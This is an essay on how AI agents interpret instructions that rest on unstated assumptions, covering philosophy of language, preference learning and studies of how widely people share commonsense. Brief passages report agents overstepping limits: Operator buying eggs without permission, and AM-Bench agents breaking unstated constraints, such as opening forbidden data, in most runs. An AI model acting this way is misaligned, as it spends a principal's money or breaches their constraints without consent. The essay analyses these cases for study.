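# Shared and idiosyncratic background assumptions: what AI can learn from aggregate human data and what each principal must supply

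## Why instructions depend on unstated assumptions

A background assumption is something a speaker leaves unstated but a listener needs in order to interpret an instruction correctly. Every instruction depends on some. People mostly don't notice these assumptions when they talk to each other, because they tend to share them. The assumptions matter more for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as booking, buying and writing code on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal.

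An office manager might tell an AI agent, "Order lunch for Thursday's visitors and keep it cheap." She does not add that the agent must pay for the food. Charging it to another company's account would be cheaper, but nearly everyone would assume that the order rules out theft. Assumptions that nearly everyone holds are shared assumptions. The manager's other unstated assumptions are less widely held. Cultures differ over whether it would be wrong to serve pork, beef, any meat, or perhaps a cold sandwich when guests expect a hot meal. The firm may have a list of approved suppliers. By "cheap", the manager may mean twelve dollars a head, or whatever costs least without embarrassing her in front of a client. Assumptions like these are idiosyncratic, meaning that they are held by a particular culture, organisation or person rather than by people at large.

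In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen without his permission. The bill was $31, according to the headline of his column, which the AI Incident Database uses as its title for the case. Most people would have understood that "find" did not mean "buy". Fowler presumably also had his own limit on what he would pay for eggs.

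### Why more words do not complete an instruction

The philosopher John Searle (1978) argued in *Literal meaning* that such gaps are unavoidable. He rejected the view that words and grammar alone fix a sentence's literal meaning, whatever the context. *What is the Literal Meaning of a Sentence?* (Itani, 1996) retells his argument using one of his examples, "The cat is on the mat". If the cat and the mat are floating in outer space, where there is no up or down, and an observer sees the cat sometimes above the mat and sometimes below it, the sentence does not settle whether the cat is on the mat. Ordinary talk of one thing being "on" another depends on gravity, a fact about the world that nobody would include in the definition of "on".

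Searle's *The Background of Meaning* (1980) compares "cut the grass" with "cut the cake". Someone who attacks a lawn with a knife has not obeyed the first order, and someone who drives a mower over a cake has not obeyed the second, though both have cut something. The word "cut" has the same meaning in both orders, and the difference comes from what people know about lawns and cakes. To show that the word is not ambiguous, Searle used a sentence about a new machine that can cut grass, hair, cakes, skin and cloth. A single use of "cut" covers all five, whereas a single use of "bank" could not cover both a financial institution and the side of a river. Where people lack such background knowledge, the order fails. Searle wrote that he would not know what to do if told to "cut the sand".

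*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes the example nearest to the office lunch, from a later book by Searle. A customer in a restaurant orders a steak with fried potatoes. He assumes, without saying so, that the waiter will not take the meal to his house, set the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. A steak set in concrete would not fulfil the order, even though he was speaking literally.

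A speaker cannot make every assumption explicit by saying more. Recanati gives two reasons for this: the assumptions behind any utterance are indefinitely many, and each added phrase needs assumptions of its own. Suppose a manager adds "from an approved supplier" to an instruction to buy food. The agent now has to assume that the approval is still in force, that it came from this firm, and that it covers food and not just stationery. The manager could spell that out too, but the new words would also depend on assumptions. Nor can anyone list the assumptions once and reuse the list, since they change with circumstances. In a place where growers slice turf into strips to sell as lawn, "cut the grass" could well be an order to slice it.

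This sounds more hopeless than it is. Recanati considers a weaker claim that survives the argument: a speaker can make any single assumption explicit, just not all of them at once. The manager can always name a price limit. What she cannot do is write an instruction that leaves nothing to the agent's understanding, so she has to choose which assumptions are worth the words. (Searle later separated a deep Background common to all human beings from local ones that belong to particular cultures, which bears on that choice.)

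### Katz's reply, and why the practical problem remains

Jerrold Katz, who defended the view that Searle attacked, replied in 1981. According to Biro, in *Competence and Performance in Use-Theories of Meaning* (1987), Katz objected that Searle had confused a language with its use. Someone who knows English can work out what a sentence means from its words and their arrangement. Judging what a speaker is doing with the sentence on a particular occasion takes a further skill, which draws on context. On this account, "The cat is on the mat" is true if and only if the cat is on the mat, whether in orbit or in a kitchen. An observer in orbit may need background assumptions to decide whether the sentence is true there. Katz thought Searle had mistaken this question about the sentence's truth value for a question about its truth conditions, meaning what would have to be so for the sentence to be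 true. Biro agrees with Katz on this point.

The reply has some merit. Itani imagines a friend asking someone whether treatment for a stammer has worked. The person answers with the tongue-twister about Peter Piper and his peck of pickled pepper, which conveys that it has. Nobody is talking about any Peter Piper, and no background determines who he is, but the sentence still has a meaning, which Katz's notion captures. Itani concludes that both notions describe real steps in understanding. A listener's grammar first decodes the sentence into an incomplete form, and context then fills that form in until it could be true or false. Itani has no interest in which of the two is called "literal meaning".

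The dispute between Searle and Katz makes little difference to the lunch order, because the agent has to place one order with one supplier at one price, and on either view sentence meaning does not determine which. Searle holds that the manager's words set no definite condition until a background is in place. Katz holds that the words have a complete meaning, but a tray of ham sandwiches for a party of observant Muslims may satisfy that meaning. Biro, though sympathetic to Katz, holds that a machine with only Katz's kind of semantic theory could not simulate a speaker, because it would lack the rules for using sentences.

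Biro compares those rules to the rules of bridge. Someone may know the words "two" and "clubs" without knowing that a bid of two clubs, if the other players pass, commits the bidder's side to taking eight tricks with clubs as trumps. Every bridge player knows that rule. Under a particular bidding convention, the same bid also signals a hand of a certain strength, but a competent player may never have learned that convention. Biro uses this contrast to show which knowledge is part of knowing a language. The contrast also applies fairly well to the manager's agent, except that the agent needs both kinds of knowledge.

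Agents can complete a task while violating constraints that their instructions leave out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, wrote a full specification for each, and then made parts of it vague or removed them. With the full specification, agents finished the work in 77.0% of runs and kept to the task's constraints, such as which data they were allowed to open, in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished about as often, 77.5%, but complied in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. The study scored every run against the original constraints, including those the agents could no longer see, and deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. The result is therefore poor evidence about the agents' good sense, but better evidence that compliance had depended on stating the constraints and that completing a task does not show that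 an agent respected what its principal took for granted.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether AI agents meet unstated requirements that they could work out. They wrote 205 scenarios set on a simulated phone. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space still expects it to keep current projects and files without a backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure doesn't show how often agents fail at everyday requests, because newer models have since replaced those tested and the study kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Reviewers also checked that each scenario relied on shared expectations rather than its author's idiosyncrasies. That made the test fairer, but it also means that an agent could get full marks without knowing what this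 manager means by "cheap".

### The data that models learn from

When the principal has not stated an assumption and nothing in the agent's surroundings reveals it, the agent has only its training to go on. Much of that training uses aggregate data, meaning text or judgments pooled from many people to train one model that serves them all. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers break a vast body of writing into short pieces called tokens and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. This requires no labeling, but good prediction depends on a great deal that writers take for granted. For example, if a character in a story walks out of a restaurant without paying, the next paragraph is more likely to describe an angry waiter than a pleased one.

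A model fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model went on to George W. Bush, then to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several further stages of training. In Lambert's account, they train it first on examples of instructions and good answers, then on human preferences, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and then on problems whose answers a program can check.

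RLHF needs preference comparisons, which are records that someone preferred one model response to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual format as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It also warns that people make these judgments under instructions, within a culture and sometimes under time pressure, and that two reasonable people may disagree. The format doesn't record any of this. Whatever affected a judgment but isn't in the data is the judgment's hidden context.

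From a large collection of comparisons developers build a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, gives it in a form that comes to this, where R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

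Suppose the prompt is the lunch order. Response A proposes a mixed platter with vegetarian dishes at ten dollars per person, and response B proposes ham sandwiches at seven. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 2 would give about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would lead to the same predictions as 2 and 1.

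Fitting a reward model means working backwards from choices to scores. If 73 of 100 people picked the platter, the score gap that makes their choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Real collections contain huge numbers of different responses, many of which appear only once or twice, so developers train a neural network to produce the scores. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's current scores assign to the person's actual choice. If the platter scores 2 and the sandwiches score 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for the platter and 1.31 for a vote for the sandwiches. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression, the ordinary statistical method for outcomes with two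 possible values, applied to reward differences. The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The scores can capture only distinctions that the compared pairs reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach only coarse distinctions. If the rejected answers suggested skipping the bill, the comparisons would teach a model not to steal lunch, but not whether seven dollars or ten counts as cheap. Pairs that differ in price would help only up to a point, because the reward model in the example gives the platter one score and the sandwiches another. It will favour the platter for every office that sends the same order, including any whose manager would have voted with the 27 for the sandwiches.

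Pretraining text and preference comparisons are both evidence about people in general, but the manager's agent also needs correct assumptions about this firm, these guests and this manager. Which assumptions can such data supply, and which must come from the principal?

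## Assumptions held by nearly everyone and assumptions held by a few

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle divided the background of language and action into the deep Background, which all human beings share, and the local practices of particular cultures. He illustrated the division in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) with a dinner party from Proust. Some of the description will puzzle readers who don't know the customs of that house, but they can still assume that the guests did not stuff the food into their ears. Searle added that the deep Background makes translation between languages possible, although differences in local practices make it difficult.

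An agent needs to know how widely people hold an assumption, but it can leave open whether biology or custom explains it. This differs slightly from Searle's division between deep and local Background. His deep Background consists largely of abilities, such as walking and coping with solid objects. Ordering lunch also relies on moral rules, such as paying for what one takes, and his examples do not settle whether such rules are deep or local. *Exposing the background* (Hutto, 2012) treats the deep part as biological and traces people's everyday understanding of one another's actions to local storytelling practices. On that account, even knowing why a host feeds her visitors might be local.

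Shared and idiosyncratic assumptions differ in how many people rely on them. People rely on an assumption if they would be surprised or would object when someone carried out their instruction in a way that violated it. Nearly everyone who gives a certain kind of instruction relies on the shared assumptions behind it, whatever their culture or organisation, while only a particular culture, organisation or person relies on an idiosyncratic one. The word "idiosyncratic" is a little misleading, because many people can hold such an assumption. Well over a billion people avoid pork on religious grounds, but billions of others do not, so an agent cannot assume that a stranger follows the rule.

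There is no natural threshold for "nearly everyone", because how much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. Agreement among nine people in ten may be enough when a mistake would mean a bland sandwich, but far too little when it would put a guest with a nut allergy in hospital.

### Culture, organisation and person

Searle's local practices are cultural. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, gives everyday examples, including how strictly people must follow the rules of public behaviour and which type of shop sells what. For the office lunch, culture may determine whether a meal has to be hot, or whether a host who orders exactly enough looks stingy.

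Organisations also have assumptions. The manager's firm has approved suppliers, and it may also usually seat visitors with the staff. Trades have assumptions too, and courts sometimes read a trade's customs into a contract that does not mention them.

Some assumptions are held by only one person or a few. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), a proposal for AI agents that remember their dealings with each user, gives the example of a householder who wants guests to keep their shoes on, a rule that few other users share. Similarly, a manager may think that wraps are too messy for a meeting. Beyer also allows for a personal level in *Meaning, Context, and Background* (2015). In the section *Towards a moderate contextualism about meaning*, he contrasts people who have first-hand knowledge of a thing with people who rely on them. Those who rely on others know the community's practices, including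 its language, but lack the personal know-how that comes with first-hand knowledge. An agent told to order from "the usual place" is in much the same position, because it understands the phrase but doesn't know which place is meant.

When assumptions from different levels conflict, the narrower one often takes precedence because it is better evidence of what this principal wants. But if the manager loves a deli that is not on the firm's list, the list takes precedence, because she is spending the firm's money and the firm is also the agent's principal. *Finding Uncommon Ground* allows for such conflicts by giving rules priority levels.

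### Numbers, mutual knowledge and kinds of assumption

Linguists use the term "common ground", which Stalnaker introduced in 1978, for what a speaker and a listener both know and can therefore leave unsaid. On the usual account, each must also know that the other knows it, so an assumption that two people share without realizing it doesn't count. *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) includes the pair's shared history in the common ground. A newly installed agent has no such history with a manager, whereas an assistant who has worked for her for six years has a great deal.

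The manager's silence on a point gives an agent poor evidence that people in general agree about it, because she leaves out both what she thinks the listener already knows and what has never crossed her mind. The list of approved suppliers is a fairly safe case, because she knows that outsiders have never seen it, so she may well mention it. The dangerous assumptions are the ones she thinks everyone shares but few people do. For example, she may assume that lunch for visitors arrives at 11:30, because it did in every office where she has worked.

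Counting the people who hold an assumption is also difficult. Schmitz (2013), in *Social Rules and the Social Background*, observes that most of Searle's examples involve taking something for granted without believing it. People on a street have a sense that they could ask a passer-by for directions. They would be shocked to find that he was a remote-controlled automaton, but they had not held the belief that he wasn't one. Similarly, people sense that a remark would be inappropriate without having a rule against it. (Schmitz also finds "assumption" an awkward word for Searle's Background, which is supposed to represent nothing. He himself thinks the Background has content, but of a kind that needs no concepts.) If he is right about the examples, asking people to list their assumptions will miss many of them. Showing people something that violates an assumption and seeing whether they object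 should work better.

The number of people who hold an assumption also doesn't show whether it is a fact, a norm or a taste. Perhaps only the manager knows the fact that the lift will be out of order on Thursday, while nearly everyone shares a distaste for rancid butter. The difference matters when people disagree. An agent can check a claim about the lift, and the claim's truth doesn't depend on how many people believe it. But the people eating the food decide whether it is too spicy. A norm, such as the rule that the host pays, applies even to a host who dislikes it.

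### Mistakes and changes of situation

An unusual assumption is idiosyncratic, rather than mistaken, if the person would keep it when better informed. Suppose the manager orders lunch for eight because she thinks eight people are coming, but the calendar lists twelve. Her assumption is unusual only because it is wrong, and she would drop it on seeing the calendar. If she never gives visitors dessert, and sees no reason to change even though she knows other firms serve it, her assumption is idiosyncratic.

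The same test appears in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, as the idea of serving the preferences people would have if they knew more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a partial solution, because people's values also change for reasons other than learning. For example, a manager who starts serving dessert after a year in a new job may not have corrected an error.

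An agent should also be slow to decide which party is mistaken. *Finding Uncommon Ground* notes that either the agent or the user may lack knowledge, and treats this separately from cases where one holds a belief the other does not share. If the manager orders for twelve and the calendar lists eight, she may know that four drivers are coming too. A common assumption can also be wrong. Many hosts, for example, assume that vegetarians eat fish.

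Some assumptions vary with the occasion. The manager might use "cheap" to mean twelve dollars a head for a routine visit and forty when a client comes to sign a contract, but assumes in both cases that the meal should suit the occasion. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes a similar point about people who want one kind of answer when exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision.

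Comparing the same person on different occasions, and different people on the same occasion, shows whether an assumption depends on the situation, the person, or both. Price limits usually depend on both. The assumption that guests will want cold drinks in a heatwave depends on the situation but hardly at all on the person. Because assumptions can change with the occasion, one past order is weak evidence about the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn more generally that a model of what people prefer in one context is unlikely to carry over to others.

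### Rules that people share until they apply them

Nearly everyone accepts that an agent should not harm bystanders, but people disagree about who counts as a bystander and what counts as harm. The visitors are bystanders because the agent works for the manager and her firm, not for them. A delivery rider whom the agent pressures to cross the city in ten minutes is presumably one too, and a vegan would also include the chicken served at the meal. Everyone counts food poisoning as harm, but some would consider it merely thoughtless to offer an observant Muslim nothing but pork, while others would consider it an injury.

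Most people can accept a rule and still fail to recognize some of the cases it covers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if developers train a model on pooled judgments of harmfulness, and most of the people judging are insensitive to, say, antisemitic tropes, the model will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more say to the people a harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects.

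People widely agree with "Do not waste money" because "waste" already means spending that should not have happened, but they can still disagree about which spending that is. A tray of leftover food looks like waste to an accountant, but a host from a culture where empty plates shame the household may see it as ordinary hospitality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give buying groceries as an example of a narrow decision in which people readily trade quality against cost, so that a single score can represent what a person wants. That seems right for one manager on one occasion, but another manager might not give up the same amount of quality to save a dollar.

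Privacy is similar. Suppose one visitor needs halal food, another has coeliac disease, and the manager has told the agent to keep the guest list private. The caterer needs to know about the meals but probably not the names. Nearly everyone thinks people should keep confidences, but whether a diet is confidential and whether the receptionist counts as an outsider depend on the guest and the firm. Gârbacea lists privacy among the matters on which averaging people's preferences would impose some people's values on everyone else.

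Beyer's discussion of colour words helps to explain why agreeing on a rule may not settle how it applies. He imagines people who have only seen apples with completely red or completely green skins and would not know what to call a half-ripe one. They know that "this is red" requires the apple to be red, but cannot tell whether the half-ripe apple qualifies. Beyer follows the philosopher Emma Borg in drawing this distinction, which is much the same as Katz's. Similarly, people can share the rule against waste but have no settled view on whether an agent breaks it by spending three dollars on computing to save two dollars on sandwiches.

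Assumptions have to be sorted into shared and idiosyncratic case by case. Nearly everyone agrees on what would breach "Pay the caterer" in an ordinary lunch order. Nearly everyone also accepts "Do not waste money", but people differ on what counts as waste.

### From nearly everyone to this principal

Even when people do agree about a case, an agent serves one principal, and has to get from the population to her. Call the assumption A. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

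1. Nearly everyone in some population holds A.
2. This principal belongs to that population.
3. Nothing about her or her request makes her less likely than the others to hold A.
4. So she probably holds A.

Premise 1 fails if the agent is wrong about what nearly everyone assumes. *LUCid* (2026), a study of long-term personalisation, gave models no information about the user and asked questions whose answers depend on where the user is. The models consistently answered as if the user were in the United States or another Western country, without mentioning the ambiguity or asking for the user's location. This is probably because people in those countries are heavily represented in the training data, but that isn't evidence that most of the world's users share their assumptions.

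Premise 2 depends on choosing a population, but a principal belongs to many. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a method for generating statements of cultural norms, does not allow its model to infer anyone's religion or cultural expectations from their name or language. It also cautions that a location reveals "the setting, not every participant's beliefs". An agent that knows a lunch is in Riyadh can infer a good deal about what caterers there will sell, but little about what a visiting Danish engineer likes to eat.

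Models can also correctly identify a user's cultural background and then underuse it in their responses. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested this with questions about images, where the right units of measurement depended on the user's background. After a single cultural cue, the best models from each family identified the background about 80% of the time, up from almost never, but their success at choosing the right units rose much more slowly.

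Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook, because the principal may be unusual in the very respect that led to the request. The office manager wrote "keep it cheap". Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of managers would pay two dollars more per head for a noticeably better lunch. Those managers write "keep it cheap" in one order out of ten, and the other 5% write it in nine out of ten. If 1,000 managers each place one order, 95 from the first group and 45 from the second will write the phrase. Only 95 of those 140 managers, or 68%, would pay the extra. An agent that relied on the 95% figure would have ignored the word "cheap", the most informative word in the instruction.

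The inference also weakens when an agent repeats it. If an order relies on 20 assumptions, each held by 95% of people and independent of the rest, the chance that a given principal holds all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real assumptions tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but a person who is typical in every respect may still be rare. Gârbacea similarly objects that models trained on pooled preferences serve an "average user" who may not exist, and that someone in the minority on several points gets a model that is wrong on all of them.

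### Two reasons to respect a shared assumption

So far, a shared assumption has served as evidence of what the principal wants. Nearly everyone offers visitors something to drink, so the manager probably wants drinks on the order. If she says that the meeting room already has a full fridge, the assumption is no longer a reason to order drinks, and the agent should leave them off.

Paying the caterer is different because the usual assumption about theft also protects people other than the manager. If the agent learns that she doesn't hold this assumption and has no objection to charging the lunch to another company's account, it should still refuse, because her indifference doesn't give it permission to take that company's money.

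A practical way to tell the reasons apart is to ask who could waive the assumption. The manager can waive the drinks, but only the other company can agree to pay for her lunch. If it does agree, perhaps because it is co-hosting the meeting, there is no objection. Many assumptions rest on both reasons. For example, the manager presumably does not want to poison her visitors, and the agent should not poison them even if she does.

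The number of people who hold an assumption can count as evidence for it, but an assumption held by only a few may still deserve protection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think there may be good reason to give copyright holders a veto even if most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. By the same reasoning, a guest's religious diet deserves respect however few people follow it. Third parties' claims on an agent can rest on idiosyncratic assumptions, which the agent will not find by asking what nearly everyone thinks.

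### Personal preferences within limits, or the norms of a role

Gârbacea and Zhi-Xuan et al. both want AI systems to serve individuals without harming others, but they set different limits. Gârbacea argues that models should learn each person's preferences, because training on pooled judgments favours the majority. She would let style, tone and level of detail vary freely. For value-laden topics and vulnerable users, she wants safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of third parties would stay the same for everyone.

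Gârbacea considers the objection that nobody could audit billions of models that behave differently or hold them to a common standard. She replies that the bounds would supply the common standard, which is fair but incomplete, because it leaves most of the work to whoever sets them. She proposes setting them through transparent deliberation, with a right to contest the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. Another objection is that a detailed profile of someone could be used to manipulate them. She concedes the danger and proposes safeguards, but she also replies that imposing majority preferences on everybody is itself a form of manipulation. That part of the reply is weaker, because a bad default may annoy the manager but does not exploit what a system has learned about her weaknesses.

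The proposal fits conversation better than errands. Gârbacea allows behaviour to vary between users when its effects are mainly internal to the user, but not when it has external effects. Almost everything the lunch agent does has external effects, since the choice of supplier affects the suppliers and the menu affects the guests. Taken literally, the rule would let the manager decide little beyond the tone of the confirmation email. Limiting the universal part to harm, which is closer to her examples, would fix this but would bring back the disagreements about what harm is. Uniform treatment would also be wrong for the guests' diets, because the agent protects each guest by adapting to that guest.

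Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target. They want an AI system to meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume to know what a person wants or pretend that hard choices are easy, and who understands the values behind a request and respects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much preference training already works this way, because the people who compare responses usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is rather than what they would want for themselves.

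If so, an agent can learn how to assist from pooled judgments without learning what this manager likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system must still learn each user's preferences, which they call a separate task. Their position is therefore closer to Gârbacea's than the two papers' titles suggest. They differ on limits, which Gârbacea treats as universal and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat as dependent on the job. A firm's purchasing agent might have a duty to refuse a supplier who is not on the list, while a personal assistant buying the same sandwiches would not.

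The ideal of a good assistant could encourage paternalism. The authors say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, so an agent could justify buying the manager a more expensive lunch than she asked for by assuming that she really cares more about her client than her budget. They would presumably answer that a good assistant also respects autonomy, so it should mention the client and then buy what she asked for.

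They themselves raise a more serious worry, that the people affected may never agree on the standards. They reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and that each party can run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. For the remaining cases, they suggest using the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Somebody then has to guess those norms by inferring what these particular people would accept from what people in general accept. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the general agreement is widespread.

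## How much people in fact agree on

In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, published a way to measure how widely common sense is shared. Liu (2024) summarizes the design for a reading group in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*. Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 short claims that someone had believed or presented as self-evident. They recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person 50 random claims. For each claim, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. This produced 102,300 ratings, about 23 per claim.

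People recruited online wrote 1,462 of the claims, starting from a topic or from half a sentence. Another 1,278, such as "A ball is round", came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, two collections of everyday knowledge that AI researchers use. The remaining 1,667 came from news articles, campaign emails from American elections and books of aphorisms (for example, "The sage treasures everything so nothing is wasted").

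### Scoring a claim

Whiting and Watts treat a claim as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they do. They measure agreement by the claim's consensus. If p is the share of raters who agree with the claim, its consensus is

$$c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

This is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree, so a claim that everyone rejects has full consensus too. The claim's awareness, a, is the share of raters who correctly predicted which side the majority would take. The overall score, called commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

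$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}$$

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) includes 22 people's ratings of the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22, 19 agreed with it, so the share agreeing, p, is 0.864. Consensus is twice the distance between p and 0.5, or 0.727. Awareness is 0.955, because 21 of the 22 predicted that most people would agree. The claim's score is the square root of consensus times awareness, √(0.727 × 0.955), or 83%.

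An ordinary average would have given nearly the same score, 84%. The geometric mean matters when one of the two parts is low. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14. Even if all 21 had predicted the majority correctly, the claim would have scored only 38%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average.

With so few raters, the score of any single claim is rough. If one more person had rejected the claim about experience, its consensus would have dropped by nine points. A claim that splits the whole population evenly would show an average consensus of about 17% in samples of 23, by chance. Comparisons between large groups of claims are more reliable.

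The median claim scored 70%. If nine raters in ten predicted the majority correctly, that score means about 77% of people gave the same answer. Whiting and Watts also scored people, by how often their own answers and their predictions matched the majority. The median person scored 79%, and most people scored about the same on both parts. So a typical rater disagreed with the majority on roughly one claim in five.

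### Why plain facts score highest

Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Claims about technology, natural science and geography scored high, while those about philosophy, social science and religion scored low. Nguyen and colleagues put the average gap between facts and opinions at 9.4 points.

Some of that gap follows from the definitions. The people who sorted the claims were told to treat an opinion as something that some people might hold true and others might not, so opinions were bound to attract more disagreement. But a gap would be likely anyway, because everyone lives with the same gravity and weather, and anyone who is wrong about whether soup goes cold soon finds out. Literal wording also leaves less to interpret, whereas two people may disagree about an aphorism only because they have read it differently.

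People are also better at predicting agreement about some subjects than others. According to CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from Watts's research group, people's estimates of how many others would agree were almost exactly right for technical claims but consistently too high for religious ones. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how many others think as one does the false consensus effect. So when the office manager wrongly believes that everyone shares an assumption, it is more likely to be about religion or manners than about whether the lunch will fit in the lift.

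Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that age, education and political leaning made little difference to how commonsensical a person was, while skill at reading other people's thoughts made some difference. This doesn't show that different groups hold the same views, because the score measures how often a person departs from the majority, not on which claims. Democrats and Republicans could get the same score while each disagreeing with the majority on a different fifth of the claims.

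### How many people share how many claims

Even when most people agree on each claim taken singly, few may agree on many claims together. Whiting and Watts therefore also measured what they call pq common sense, in which a fraction p of the people all agree on a fraction q of the claims. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla rate three claims about visitors' lunches: that there should be a vegetarian dish, that lunch should start at noon, and that it should end with coffee. Ann and Ben agree on only the first two, and Carla agrees with Ben on only the third. The largest group that agrees on two of the three claims is Ann and Ben, so p is two thirds when q is two thirds. No two people agree on all three, so p falls to one third when q is 1.

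Nobody had rated all 4,407 claims, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the real ratings to predict the missing ones, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains. Real ratings fill about 1% of the full grid of people and claims, which has just over nine million cells. The researchers took 50 claims from across the range of scores and searched for the largest groups of people with the same beliefs. Liu reports that about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims and almost nobody shared half. Whiting and Watts think even these figures are probably too high, partly because the model's predictions tended to overstate agreement.

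The 8% figure is compatible with wide agreement on each claim, because small departures add up, as they did for the order that relied on 20 assumptions. If 81% of people gave the usual answers to each of twelve claims, and their departures were unrelated, only 8% would give the usual answers to all twelve.

### Language models on the same claims

A model trained on pooled text might know the majority view even where individuals depart from it. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models, released between October 2022 and August 2025, the same two questions about all 4,407 claims. Ten were closed models: Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Mistral-Large. Anyone can download the other 25, which came from the Falcon, Flan-T5, Gemma, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen2 and DBRX families. Developers have since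 released much stronger models.

The researchers first scored each model as if it were one more participant. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, scored 82% and beat 64.5% of participants, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. The human median is a fairly easy standard for a model of people in general. A system that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% and beat practically everyone, because nearly every person disagrees with the majority on some items. No model could do quite that well in practice, because the majority answer among 23 raters on a divisive aphorism depends partly on chance.

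Within a family, larger models usually did better, with an average gain of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. But Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model from 2022, did about as well as the better version of GPT-4 Turbo, so these results don't show whether the newest models score much higher.

The scores also showed no clear relation to a model's popularity on LMArena, a website where users pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. The correlation across 24 models was 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a sample that small could miss a moderate relation. Developers build reward models from the same kind of preference comparisons. If the result holds up, people can prefer a model that is no better than another at identifying what most people think.

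In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a simulated population. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 70%, they counted 70% of its population as agreeing. For the claim about running a country, 95% of GPT-3.5's simulated population agreed, but only 40% expected others to agree. The claim therefore scored 60% in the simulation, compared with 83% among real people.

Across all the claims, the best simulated populations' scores correlated with the human scores at up to 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. When the researchers repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated with each other at 0.60. That figure understates how far the models fell short, because each half had only about 12 raters per claim, which made both sets of scores noisy, whereas the researchers compared the models with the full human sample. With the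 usual statistical correction for sample size, a perfect simulation would have reached a correlation of roughly 0.87.

Many of the models also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on questions that divided people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on instructions and human preferences causes this by pushing a model towards a single highly rewarded answer. Whatever the cause, a model's confidence in an assumption is poor evidence that people agree on it.

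The best single model accounted for 17% of the variation in the human scores, and a weighted combination of all 35 accounted for 36%. But the researchers needed the human scores to set the weights, so a developer could not build this combination from training data alone.

### What the claims leave out

Nguyen and colleagues report in their supplement that all but ten of the 2,141 people originally recruited were in the United States. All the claims were in English. Agreement among Americans who take online surveys probably overstates agreement among people in general. A model could also lose points for answers that match the views of most people worldwide but not those of most Americans.

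The choice of claims has the opposite effect, because 38% of the collection comes from news, campaign emails and aphorisms, and many of these claims are contentious. One email claim, "Partisan politics and the democrats have held up real change", is unlike anything that an instruction to buy lunch depends on.

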